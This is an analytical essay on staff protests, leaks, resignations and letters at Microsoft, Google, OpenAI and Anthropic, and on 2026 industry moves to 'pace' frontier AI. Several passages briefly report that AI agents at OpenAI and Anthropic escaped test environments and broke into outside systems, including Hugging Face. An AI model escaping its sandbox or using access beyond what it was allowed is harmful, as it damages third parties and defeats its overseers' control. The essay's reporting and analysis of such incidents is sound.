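A joint refusal by the large cloud companies would have been harder to get around. The unit had turned to Microsoft because it lacked the storage for a whole population's calls. But one source told +972 Magazine that buying servers would have been much cheaper than using Microsoft's, so even a joint refusal might only have delayed the project.

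### Why Microsoft acted

Microsoft and the campaigners gave different explanations. Smith told staff that the company does not "provide technology to facilitate mass surveillance of civilians" anywhere, and thanked The Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access. He acknowledged that many employees cared about the issue but didn't credit the protests. Nasr told Democracy Now! that Microsoft had investigated and acted only because of organising. He pointed out that the company published its first review days before a planned protest at its Build conference, and announced the second shortly before protesters set up camp at its headquarters.

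Both had an interest in their version. Microsoft wouldn't want to reward people it had just fired, and an organiser needs to show supporters that organising works. The order of events is better evidence. Staff had campaigned for well over a year before the August investigation, and the company had responded mainly by firing people and clearing itself. Microsoft cut off the services fifty days after the investigation appeared. The encampment and the sit-in came after Microsoft had opened the second review, so they can't have caused it, though they may have hurried the decision to cut off the services.

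Staff pressure may have mattered more indirectly. Microsoft said it carried out the first review after hearing concerns from employees and the public. The campaign may also have encouraged insiders to talk to journalists, but nobody has shown who leaked the documents or why.

The case for the leak is stronger, because Microsoft's first review, conducted without it, found no wrongdoing. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, says the review cleared the company partly because "those who knew most told the least". Israel-based staff, some of them veterans of Unit 8200, appeared to understand the military purpose of the work, but this did not come out in the review. The leaked documents provided evidence that did not depend on what those staff disclosed.

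The terms of service alone can't explain the decision, since they already applied in February, when the Associated Press reported that Azure held data from mass surveillance. The August report was more specific, giving a unit, a type of data, a location and a volume, all of which Microsoft could check against its own records without reading a customer's files. Once those records supported parts of the story, the company had to enforce its terms or accept that they meant little.

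The breach also explains why Microsoft conceded so little. The company's terms forbid using its services for mass surveillance or to harm people, but proving harm would have meant tracing specific recordings to specific airstrikes. The storage of intercepted calls was easier to prove, and Microsoft withdrew only the services connected with it. Nasr, who compared the services to knives, complained that Microsoft had stopped selling only one of them, and to only one part of the customer.

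The August report was also more embarrassing than February's because it involved Nadella personally. Microsoft said he attended only ten minutes of the meeting with Sariel. The embarrassment and the more precise evidence came from the same leak, so their effects cannot be separated.

Investors probably mattered less. In July 2025, 60 shareholders asked Microsoft to review how it monitored customers who misuse its AI tools. Together they held $80 million in shares, about 0.002% of a company then worth nearly $4 trillion. The National (2026) reports that in December 2025 shareholders rejected a proposal to assess how well Microsoft's human rights checks worked.

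European law is another possible factor. In 2022 Israel's justice ministry warned that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains could lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel, and that the Netherlands was preparing a similar law. Microsoft's lawyers presumably knew of this risk, but the company has not given it as a reason.

### Could the same thing have happened at Google?

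Google's staff had organised against Nimbus for longer, and more of them lost their jobs. If staff pressure were enough, Google should have given way first. Money doesn't obviously explain the difference either, because in 2023 Microsoft expected its partnership with Unit 8200 to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years, comparable to half the Nimbus contract.

Microsoft described its relationship with the ministry as a standard commercial one, under terms that let it withdraw a service from a customer that misused it. Google, however, had agreed not to deny Nimbus services to particular government bodies, so cutting off one intelligence unit would have risked breaking its contract. A leak as detailed as Microsoft's could have embarrassed Google, but it would have given managers less contractual basis for acting.

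These are only two companies, and they differed in other ways. Google, for example, had dropped its pledge on surveillance in February 2025. But the Nimbus clause suggests that customers can protect themselves against this kind of leverage if they anticipate it before signing. Berger expects that security agencies may avoid relying on private companies, especially foreign ones, if such cut-offs become common. The agencies could also ask for terms like Nimbus's.

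### Microsoft after the cut-off

Covington finished its work without changing its factual findings. Microsoft published its summary in June 2026 and announced stricter checks before it signs national security contracts, as well as regular reviews of how customers' projects change. Davies and Abraham (2026) report in *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures* that the company will also change how it oversees employees who hold security clearances from foreign governments. This responds to a weakness that the first review exposed, since a clearance can stop employees from telling Microsoft what they are working on. The technology news site The Decoder pointed out that the summary did not mention staff departures at Microsoft Israel.

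The company also opened a channel for employees to report concerns, anonymously if they wish, about how customers use its technology. Managers might now hear about a problem before the press does. But they still decide how to respond, and an internal report doesn't put them under the public pressure that the leak did. Leaking is riskier for the employee, because whistleblower laws, including California's for frontier AI companies, generally protect reports to the authorities better than leaks to the press.

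No Azure for Apartheid has not won its main demand, that Microsoft cut ties with the Israeli military. Its organisers were still calling for this in August 2026, a year after the encampment, according to KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026). A shareholder proposal published by the faith-based group IPJC (2026) again criticised Microsoft's human rights checks, on the grounds that The Guardian, rather than the company, had found the misuse.

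The Palestinians whose calls the unit recorded depend on Microsoft to enforce its terms of service, because they are not parties to the contract. Data protection law gives outsiders another route. In December 2026 two advocacy groups, The Rights Forum and Eko, asked the Dutch data protection authority to investigate Microsoft over an app that Palestinians must use to apply for Israeli permits to work, travel for medical care or visit family. Anadolu Agency's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app* reports that the groups based their complaint on a whistleblower's internal records, which Amnesty International's Security Lab had reviewed. The groups say the records show that Microsoft's Dutch servers run the app's monitoring, security and login functions. If the authority agrees that this breaks the law, it could order changes whether or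 not Microsoft finds a breach of its own terms.

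## Departures from OpenAI, 2020 to 2024

The protesters at Google and Microsoft objected to particular customers, while the disputes at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, were about who should run the company and how to weigh safety against product launches. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person, benefits all of humanity. It later added a for-profit arm to pay for computing power and left the nonprofit's board in charge of both.

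Starting in late 2020, a group of OpenAI's leaders left and founded a competitor, Anthropic. In November 2023, nearly all of the staff threatened to leave at once. In 2024, safety researchers resigned one after another, and some publicly criticized the company.

### The founding of Anthropic

Dario Amodei led OpenAI's work on GPT-3, a large language model from 2020. He left at the end of that year with his sister Daniela, a manager at the company, and nearly a dozen colleagues. Fortune reports that Anthropic's seven founders left partly because they thought OpenAI emphasized commercial products too much and safety too little. According to The Decoder, Amodei says he had no technical disagreement with OpenAI's leaders but no longer believed they were sincere. Although he ran GPT-3, people above him made the key decisions on governance, safety studies and the release of models.

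A Wall Street Journal investigation that To Vima republished found more ordinary motives as well. Amodei felt that Altman underplayed his contributions, and he was angry to learn that Altman and Brockman were going to meet Barack Obama without him. He also fought to keep Brockman off the language model project.

In Hirschman's terms, Amodei tried voice for years before he chose exit. He considered quitting when Brockman suggested selling AGI to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, which include Russia and China. In 2018 he agreed to stay on condition that Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, would not be in charge. In 2019 he asked to become vice president of research, and Altman agreed. When Altman came to his house in late 2020 to ask him to stay, Amodei said he would have to report directly to the board and could not work with Brockman. Those were demands for power,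 but he could hardly have changed OpenAI's safety decisions without more of it.

Before leaving OpenAI, Amodei wrote a memo that divided AI companies into two types. A "market" company tries to improve the world by selling products, while a "public good" company does safety research and deals with the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He thought the ideal was 75% public good and 25% market. Outsiders can't easily measure Anthropic's mix, but the market part has grown very large. By spring 2026, investors valued Anthropic and OpenAI at more than $300 billion each, and both were preparing to go public. Fortune reports that Anthropic expected to break even in 2028, two years before OpenAI.

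Supporters of the exit argue that Anthropic raised safety standards, because a successful company with strong safeguards puts pressure on its rivals to match them. The best evidence is the companies' published safety policies. In September 2023 Anthropic committed itself to stronger safeguards as its models became more dangerous. OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. However, the British government was also asking companies for such policies before its AI safety summit in November 2023, and outside researchers had been developing the idea, so OpenAI and Google DeepMind might have published theirs without Anthropic's example. A written policy is also weak evidence of how a company behaves when a launch is due.

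Anthropic gave safety researchers another place to work. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's main long-term safety team, joined it after resigning in 2024. Employees with another job offer can object more freely, but it is also easier for them to stop objecting and leave.

Critics answer that the exit added a competitor and sped up the race. They argue that OpenAI could replace the people who left. It lost the head of GPT-3 and still released ChatGPT two years later, so the departures did not visibly hold it back. Those who left also kept building large language models, now with a second organisation to raise money and buy chips for them. Anthropic has been racing to list its shares before OpenAI, and Amodei told Business Today (2026) that "we'll see who wins in the market".

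The evidence that Anthropic added competition is stronger than the evidence that it raised standards. Amodei has privately likened OpenAI and other rivals to tobacco companies that knowingly sell a harmful product. The comparison is partly marketing, but if he believes it, he can't think his example has improved them much. It is harder to say how much the added competition has sped up AI development, because Google and others were already competing with OpenAI. It's also unclear what Anthropic's founders could have achieved by staying at OpenAI. They would have been there in November 2023, when the board tried to remove Altman, but he had overruled them before.

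### The staff threat of November 2023

The board fired Altman on 17 November 2023. Tasha McCauley, one of the four directors who voted to remove him, later testified that the board's concerns included resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior managers. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Sutskever, another of the four, had been worried about Altman's leadership for about a year. He helped collect evidence and draft a memo to the board, according to AI News' *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* (2026).

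They were testifying in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now owns a competing AI company. The jury sided with OpenAI (KTVU, *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*, 2026). Musk's claims were about the nonprofit's mission and money, so the verdict doesn't settle whether the board had good reason to fire Altman.

Altman, Brockman and Microsoft negotiated with the board all weekend but failed to change its mind. Early on Monday Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that he had hired Altman and Brockman to run a new research group, while OpenAI presented an interim chief executive. By the end of that day 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow them to Microsoft, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The employees demanded that all the current directors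 resign after appointing two new independent directors, and that Altman and Brockman return.

Few employee threats have succeeded as quickly or as completely as the one by OpenAI's staff. Altman was back five days after his dismissal, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. The staff did not get everything, because the fourth director stayed and Altman had to accept an internal investigation (Meyer, 2023, *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft*).

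One reason was that 97% of OpenAI's staff signed the letter, whereas the roughly 4,000 people who signed the Maven letter at Google were a small minority of the company. If the board had refused and then refilled every vacated post after a year with people 70% as good, OpenAI would have lost 97% × (12/24 + 12/24 × 30%), or about 63% of two years' output, by the replaceability formula. That estimate is optimistic, because nobody could have hired 747 such people in a year, and few would have wanted to join a company in that state.

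Microsoft had also assured the staff that it had jobs for all of them, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023). They could carry out their threat together, without months of job hunting that might break up the group. Microsoft made the offer because it had invested heavily in OpenAI and built its products on OpenAI's models. Nadella testified that he feared a mass departure and wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* quotes him as saying, "We wanted to hang on to the band."

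The third reason was money. Investors had offered to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the sale was due to finish in early December. *The OpenAI saga is far from over* (Shontell, 2023) described the sale as "as good as dead" without Altman. Jobs at Microsoft would not have rescued it, so the staff had a strong financial reason to want him back at OpenAI and to make their threat as convincing as possible.

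This may explain why people who did not trust Altman signed the letter. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, signed it. In 2026 she testified that Altman had told different people opposite things and created chaos among executives (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Sutskever signed too, three days after helping to fire Altman, and later said he had not wanted OpenAI to be destroyed. He also criticised his fellow directors for rushing, being inexperienced and relying on poor legal advice. Other employees knew little about the board's case because the directors never explained it clearly. McCauley said the directors heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup".

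The staff's threat to leave was probably decisive. Microsoft and the investors had pressed the board all weekend without success, and it gave in only after almost all the employees signed the petition. Without them, Microsoft would have hired only two executives and a few of their friends. But the threat depended on Microsoft's offer, because otherwise the employees would have had no jobs to go to. Investors also stood to lose a great deal, and Shontell understood that a venture capital firm had helped draft the petition.

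The episode supports Belfield's view that cohesion and scarce skills give AI staff great bargaining power, but it also shows that staff can use that power for something other than restraint. The nonprofit board was supposed to resist pressure from investors, and the staff sided with the investors to restore a chief executive. They threatened to withhold their labour from the board, not from AI development, since they would have done much the same research at Microsoft.

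The new board was less independent of Microsoft, and some staff thought it was less interested in safety. Nadella and his colleagues discussed 14 candidates for the board and vetoed at least two, though he described their input as suggestions. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones.

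### The promise of 20% of compute

Sutskever lost his board seat and never returned to work. This mattered to the superalignment team, which he and Leike had led since July 2023. Its task was to find ways to control future AI systems more capable than all humans combined. When OpenAI announced the team, it promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

The team never received anything close to 20% of that compute, according to six people cited in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). Executives routinely refused the team's requests for chips beyond its quarterly budget. The shortage held back its more ambitious projects, though in December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one.

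The promise was loosely worded. OpenAI never told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. The 20% was also a share of the compute OpenAI had in July 2023, so the company could have kept its promise while spending an ever smaller share of its resources on the problem. If it had spread the 20% evenly and doubled its total compute every year, the team's share would have fallen from 5% in the first year to about 0.6% in the fourth. If OpenAI meant to leave most of the compute to the last year, nobody can tell whether it would have delivered, because it disbanded the team in less than a year.

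Five of the sources said the shortage grew worse after the fight over Altman. One disagreed and said it had existed from the beginning. The sources also said Sutskever was the only member of the team with enough political influence to win chips for it. If so, the staff who brought Altman back in 2023 also weakened their safety colleagues, probably without meaning to.

OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure in mid-May 2024, and Leike resigned within days. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get compute. Goldman (2024) reported that he also urged the employees who stayed to change the company's culture, telling them "I am counting on you". OpenAI then disbanded Leike's team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members.

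More people left over the summer. Fortune (2024) named eight, including the co-founder John Schulman. They left over a period of months, and most of the company stayed. More importantly, the company lost safety work that its leadership had already declined to support. A company has to worry when the model builders it depends on threaten to leave, but one that has denied a safety team chips loses little that it values when the team leaves, and the people who leave give up the work they most wanted done.

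Sutskever founded a competing AI company in 2024, as Amodei had done before him. He kept a stake in OpenAI that was worth about $7 billion by May 2026.

### The exit agreements

Most people who left OpenAI could not afford to criticise it. Departing employees had to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company or lose their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. Those who signed and later criticised OpenAI in public could also lose their shares. The agreement forbade them to reveal that the clause existed. Some employees had only a week to decide, according to Gizmodo.

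Daniel Kokotajlo, who researched the likely future of AI at OpenAI, refused to sign when he left in April 2024. He put nearly $2 million at risk, according to AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers. The news site Vox reported the terms in May, as Leike and Sutskever were leaving.

Altman said he was "genuinely embarrassed", that he had not known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never used it to take anyone's shares. Vox then published leaked documents, and Business Insider reported that one of them, dated April 2023, bore Altman's signature. He may have signed it without reading it closely, but he could no longer easily blame a mistake by more junior staff.

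On 23 May, about a week after the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares, whether or not they had signed. It also promised to remove the language from its exit paperwork. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that OpenAI released most former staff from their non-disparagement clauses, but not those whose agreement also bound the company.

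OpenAI's decision to drop the terms is the clearest success of the 2024 departures. The company had used them for years and apologised for not changing them sooner, so it probably would not have dropped them that month without the exposure. As with Microsoft and Unit 8200, change came after documents leaked, when complaints inside the company had not achieved it. OpenAI also gave up little. By its own account it had never enforced the clause, and dropping it lost no revenue and delayed no product. Google made a similar concession in 2026 while keeping its Pentagon contract.

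OpenAI may have kept one way of punishing critics. Its shares did not trade on a stock exchange, so employees could usually sell only when the company arranged a sale. In June 2024 Saunders, who had left the superalignment team that February, wrote in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* that OpenAI still hadn't said whether it might permanently exclude critics from these sales. Exclusion could leave former employees with shares they were unable to sell.

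Some former staff have since spoken openly, including twelve who filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit in April 2025. One of them, Todor Markov, accused Altman of lying to employees about how much he had known of OpenAI's exit practices, according to Fortune (2025). Markov by then worked at Anthropic, a competitor, which gave him a possible motive as well as more freedom to talk. The twelve might have spoken out under the old terms too, but they would have had far more to lose.

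### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. The AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed it.

The signatories argued that AI companies know a lot about the risks of their systems but have little duty to tell anyone. Employees could disclose those risks, but confidentiality agreements stop them. Ordinary whistleblower laws don't help much because they mainly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the dangers that worried the signatories were legal.

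They made four requests of the companies:

- Drop agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and don't punish critics through their shares.
- Set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body.
- Let staff discuss risks openly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- Don't retaliate against people who make confidential information about risks public after other channels have failed.

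The last request was the most radical because it would have excused some leaks. The signatories limited it by accepting that employees should first try a proper anonymous channel once one existed.

The list of signatories is evidence of the problem they described. Five of the thirteen still worked at an AI company. The four at OpenAI signed anonymously, and the fifth, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, gave his name. Seven months earlier, nearly all of OpenAI's staff had signed a letter attacking their board. But that letter supported the man who would be their boss if it succeeded, so signing was fairly safe, and refusing may have felt riskier.

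The letter contained no new facts about a particular model or decision, which limited its force. The news site Platformer headlined a column that week *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* Kokotajlo told The New York Times that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to build AGI first, but outsiders couldn't check this claim against the company's records the way Microsoft's lawyers could check The Guardian's report. The signatories could fairly reply that the contracts they were protesting stopped them from giving details.

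OpenAI had already met part of the first request when it changed its exit terms in May. The remaining requests were voluntary for the companies until legislators took up the subject, most notably in California, which later passed a law protecting some disclosures.

### Releases and safety teams after the departures

There is no sign that the departures slowed OpenAI's releases. The company demonstrated its new model GPT-4o in the same week that Sutskever and Leike left, and in September 2024 it released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. In their reply to Leike, Altman and Brockman promised more rigorous testing of the models they were building, but not fewer models or longer gaps between them. Campbell testified that during her years at OpenAI the company had shifted its focus from research toward commercial products, though she gave no figures.

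OpenAI has also kept breaking up its safety teams. At the end of 2024 it dissolved the AGI Readiness team, where Campbell worked on the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. She could have sought another job at the company but saw none that would let her continue this work, so she left. In September 2024 OpenAI had created a mission alignment team to promote its founding mission. It disbanded that team early in 2026, moving the team's seven employees elsewhere and making its leader "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

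OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left in July 2026 as the company merged its safety and research teams under a new vice president (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). The following month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. Only weeks earlier, OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

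OpenAI denied disbanding the team. A spokesperson told Constantin (*OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026) that it had leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself, all reporting to a new head of safety, Saachi Jain. Both accounts describe separate people in charge of separate risks, and nobody seems to have lost a job. They differ on whether this still amounts to one team.

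A company can reorganise its safety teams without reducing safety work. In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes considered the case for moving the superalignment researchers into the wider research department in 2024, while accepting that critics had good reason to be sceptical. Researchers who sit with the people training a model may find problems earlier and have more say in fixing them. The superalignment team had been separate, and executives had refused it chips. But safety staff inside a product or research group may answer to managers whose main job is to ship the model. Dividing the risks among several groups also makes it easier to miss a danger that no one group is responsible for.

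The names of teams are a poor measure of how seriously OpenAI takes safety. The number of people doing safety work and their share of compute would be better measures. The promise of 20% of compute was an attempt at such a measure. The departures of 2024 exposed the promise's failure but did not get the team the compute. People were still resigning from OpenAI over safety two years later.

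## Letters and resignations over the pace of AI, 2023 to 2026

The safety researchers who left OpenAI in 2024 wanted the company to change its priorities. Other campaigns have tried to slow AI development as a whole, which is harder because a company that slows down alone may only let its rivals get ahead. Since the summer of 2026, the usual word for this aim has been "pacing", meaning slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work and oversight can keep up.

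### Letters from outside the companies

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If the laboratories didn't agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk. No frontier AI company announced a pause. In April, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, so a formal promise from OpenAI to pause might have changed little. Musk launched his own AI company in July.

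In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement urging the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed it, along with Hinton and Bengio. Signing didn't commit the three executives to any action, and their companies kept building larger models. But their signatures are useful evidence of what they believed well before their own staff organised over the pace of AI.

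In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further than before and called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental work. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it. The signatories ranged from Hinton and Bengio to Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, but no government adopted the ban.

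Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so he compared studying them to learn how to control powerful AI to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He thought an extra year or two would be far more valuable in 2026, since researchers can learn from current models how powerful AI systems go wrong.

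### The staff letter of July 2026

By June 2026 Anthropic was asking for something close to what the 2023 signatories had wanted. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, on 4 June it became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. It disclosed that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of its internal code, and warned that AI might be close to building its own successors without meaningful human oversight. That month, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei complained that political institutions were moving far too slowly for the technology.

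On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of a test environment and into other companies' systems. A week later, employees of several competing companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It argued that AI companies might soon automate AI research, that progress could then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that no company or country could risk slowing down alone.

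The signatories did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at an advocacy group, had talked to many of them. He told Beatrice Nolan that "they don't want a pause", only the ability to arrange one if they ever need it (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved the list on the day of publication and counted 1,134 signatories, 867 named and 267 anonymous (*Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*). Anthropic employed 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The total passed 1,200 the next day. Some signatories had taken part in earlier disputes, including Leike and Schulman, who had left OpenAI in 2024, and Liguori, who would leave Google DeepMind that October.

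More than three quarters of the signatories gave their names. In the "Right to Warn" letter two years earlier, four of the five signatories who still worked at an AI company stayed anonymous. Signing was much safer this time because senior executives had signed too, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan, and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

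In *Pacing the Frontier*, staff and executives jointly asked a government for help, and the companies could support the letter without changing their own plans. It was hardly voice in Hirschman's sense, unlike the Maven letter, whose signers at Google wanted their chief executive to give something up.

The government has done some of what they asked. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomed a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and a White House accord that encouraged companies to let in outside evaluators. Both could make a later agreement easier to reach, but neither gives anyone the means to slow AI development.

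### The resignations of autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon, who had signed the July letter, resigned from Anthropic in early September in a long post on X. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, quotes him as saying of the two, "Neither company is acting responsibly." His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

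Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, but this time two prominent colleagues backed Coxon publicly and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

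Joe Benton, another researcher, resigned in September. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. That month Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies.

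There is no sign that losing these people's labour delayed any of the companies' models. If the resignations had an effect, it came through the attention they drew and the pressure that attention put on executives.

### Amodei's call for a slowdown

Amodei published the first of his two essays on 12 September, within a week of Coxon's resignation. He wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, although progress would still seem fast. He did not want to halt training. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had done so. He proposed three steps:

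1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, as banks sometimes do with regulators. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes that difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can check compliance.

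Altman and Musk both responded favourably, according to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. Altman also supported giving independent evaluators employee-like access.

David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, replied that the companies were already free to slow down. That is true, and Anthropic used that freedom two months later. But his reply doesn't address the signatories' main point, which was about incentives. If every company would prefer a general slowdown to a race, but would rather race than slow down alone, each will keep racing. Axios called this a prisoner's dilemma in its headline. A rule that binds every company could solve it.

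RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), put rough numbers on a similar argument. Suppose a company thinks AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if it leads the race, and 60% if a less careful rival does. Stopping alone would cut the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points. This reasoning is weak because every company can use it. If each believes it is the careful one, all of them continue, though at most one is right. Coxon made much the same complaint about Anthropic, describing its staff as "locked in a race to get there first" because they expected nobody else to be as responsible.

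Sacks's reply is stronger as a question about whether companies are sincere. A company that believed its own warnings might give up some of its lead without waiting for a treaty, and how much it gave up would show how seriously it took those warnings.

AI companies that agree to slow down together, rather than each deciding alone, risk breaking American antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. A good motive is not necessarily a defence. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman thought safety work need not wait for one. On 18 September, six days after the essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported that they regarded the leaders' public support for a slowdown as an illegal agreement. Matching public statements are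 weak evidence of a secret deal, but the suit gave every company's lawyers a reason to prefer individual promises to joint ones.

### What the companies did

OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused some work in the summer. OpenAI disclosed that its models had got out of test environments and into real systems, and about a week later Anthropic disclosed that its own models had done the same. Both companies suspended some evaluations while they added safeguards. Altman said the incident at OpenAI had also forced the company to pause training. OpenAI shut down and encrypted one of the models involved, a research prototype it had never meant to release. By 28 August it was training a new model, significantly more powerful than any it had released.

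OpenAI's next pause began in September but became public only on 30 November, when Altman and Brockman wrote that the company had stopped training and evaluating its top models "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI". The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) points out that they named no outside body that had verified this. That autumn OpenAI also scrapped a model called Astra 6.1, a larger step than postponing it. But OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by the middle of November, so its customers did not wait long for a better model.

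Amodei's second essay appeared on the same day as Altman and Brockman's. In it, he announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January". Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend). Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

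If the leading company is *L* weeks ahead of the next and delays its work by *d* weeks, the world's most advanced model arrives at most min(*d*, *L*) weeks later than it would have, because once the lead is used up, the second company reaches that level first. A six-week delay could slow the frontier by the full six weeks if the leader is three months ahead, but might not slow it at all if the leader has no lead. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported on 17 November that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Anthropic's best public model. If the companies' unreleased models were equally close, Anthropic's delay would mostly have helped OpenAI. Anthropic might influence the field more by making it easier for OpenAI to wait as well.

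Anthropic also may not have given up six weeks of work. Archimedes, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining a set of models and would have spent the time refining them anyway. If so, it lost less by postponing the next one. A disclosure four days later made this more plausible. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026), in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, reported that Anthropic had three unreleased models, dating from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released.

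On the other hand, the claim was specific, and many employees could have contradicted it if it were false. Jacob Young, a third commenter, expected that someone would blow the whistle if Anthropic were using the delay as cover for racing ahead. That expectation is reasonable given the leaks at Microsoft and OpenAI. But an employee could expose a false claim about dates much more easily than prove that the delay did the company no harm.

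Amodei also announced an experimental rule. After Anthropic trains a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using that model in research on making future models more capable, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The rule is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones.

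If the rule had covered all three of the unreleased models, it would have kept the newest one out of capability research for 42 days between August and November, about a third of the time. Researchers could still have used the previous model on those days, so Anthropic would have lost only the difference between the two models. That loss is small, but it would grow if AI took over more of the research and new models arrived more often. Amodei presented the rule as a first step towards a legal speed limit.

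### A limit based on pretraining loss

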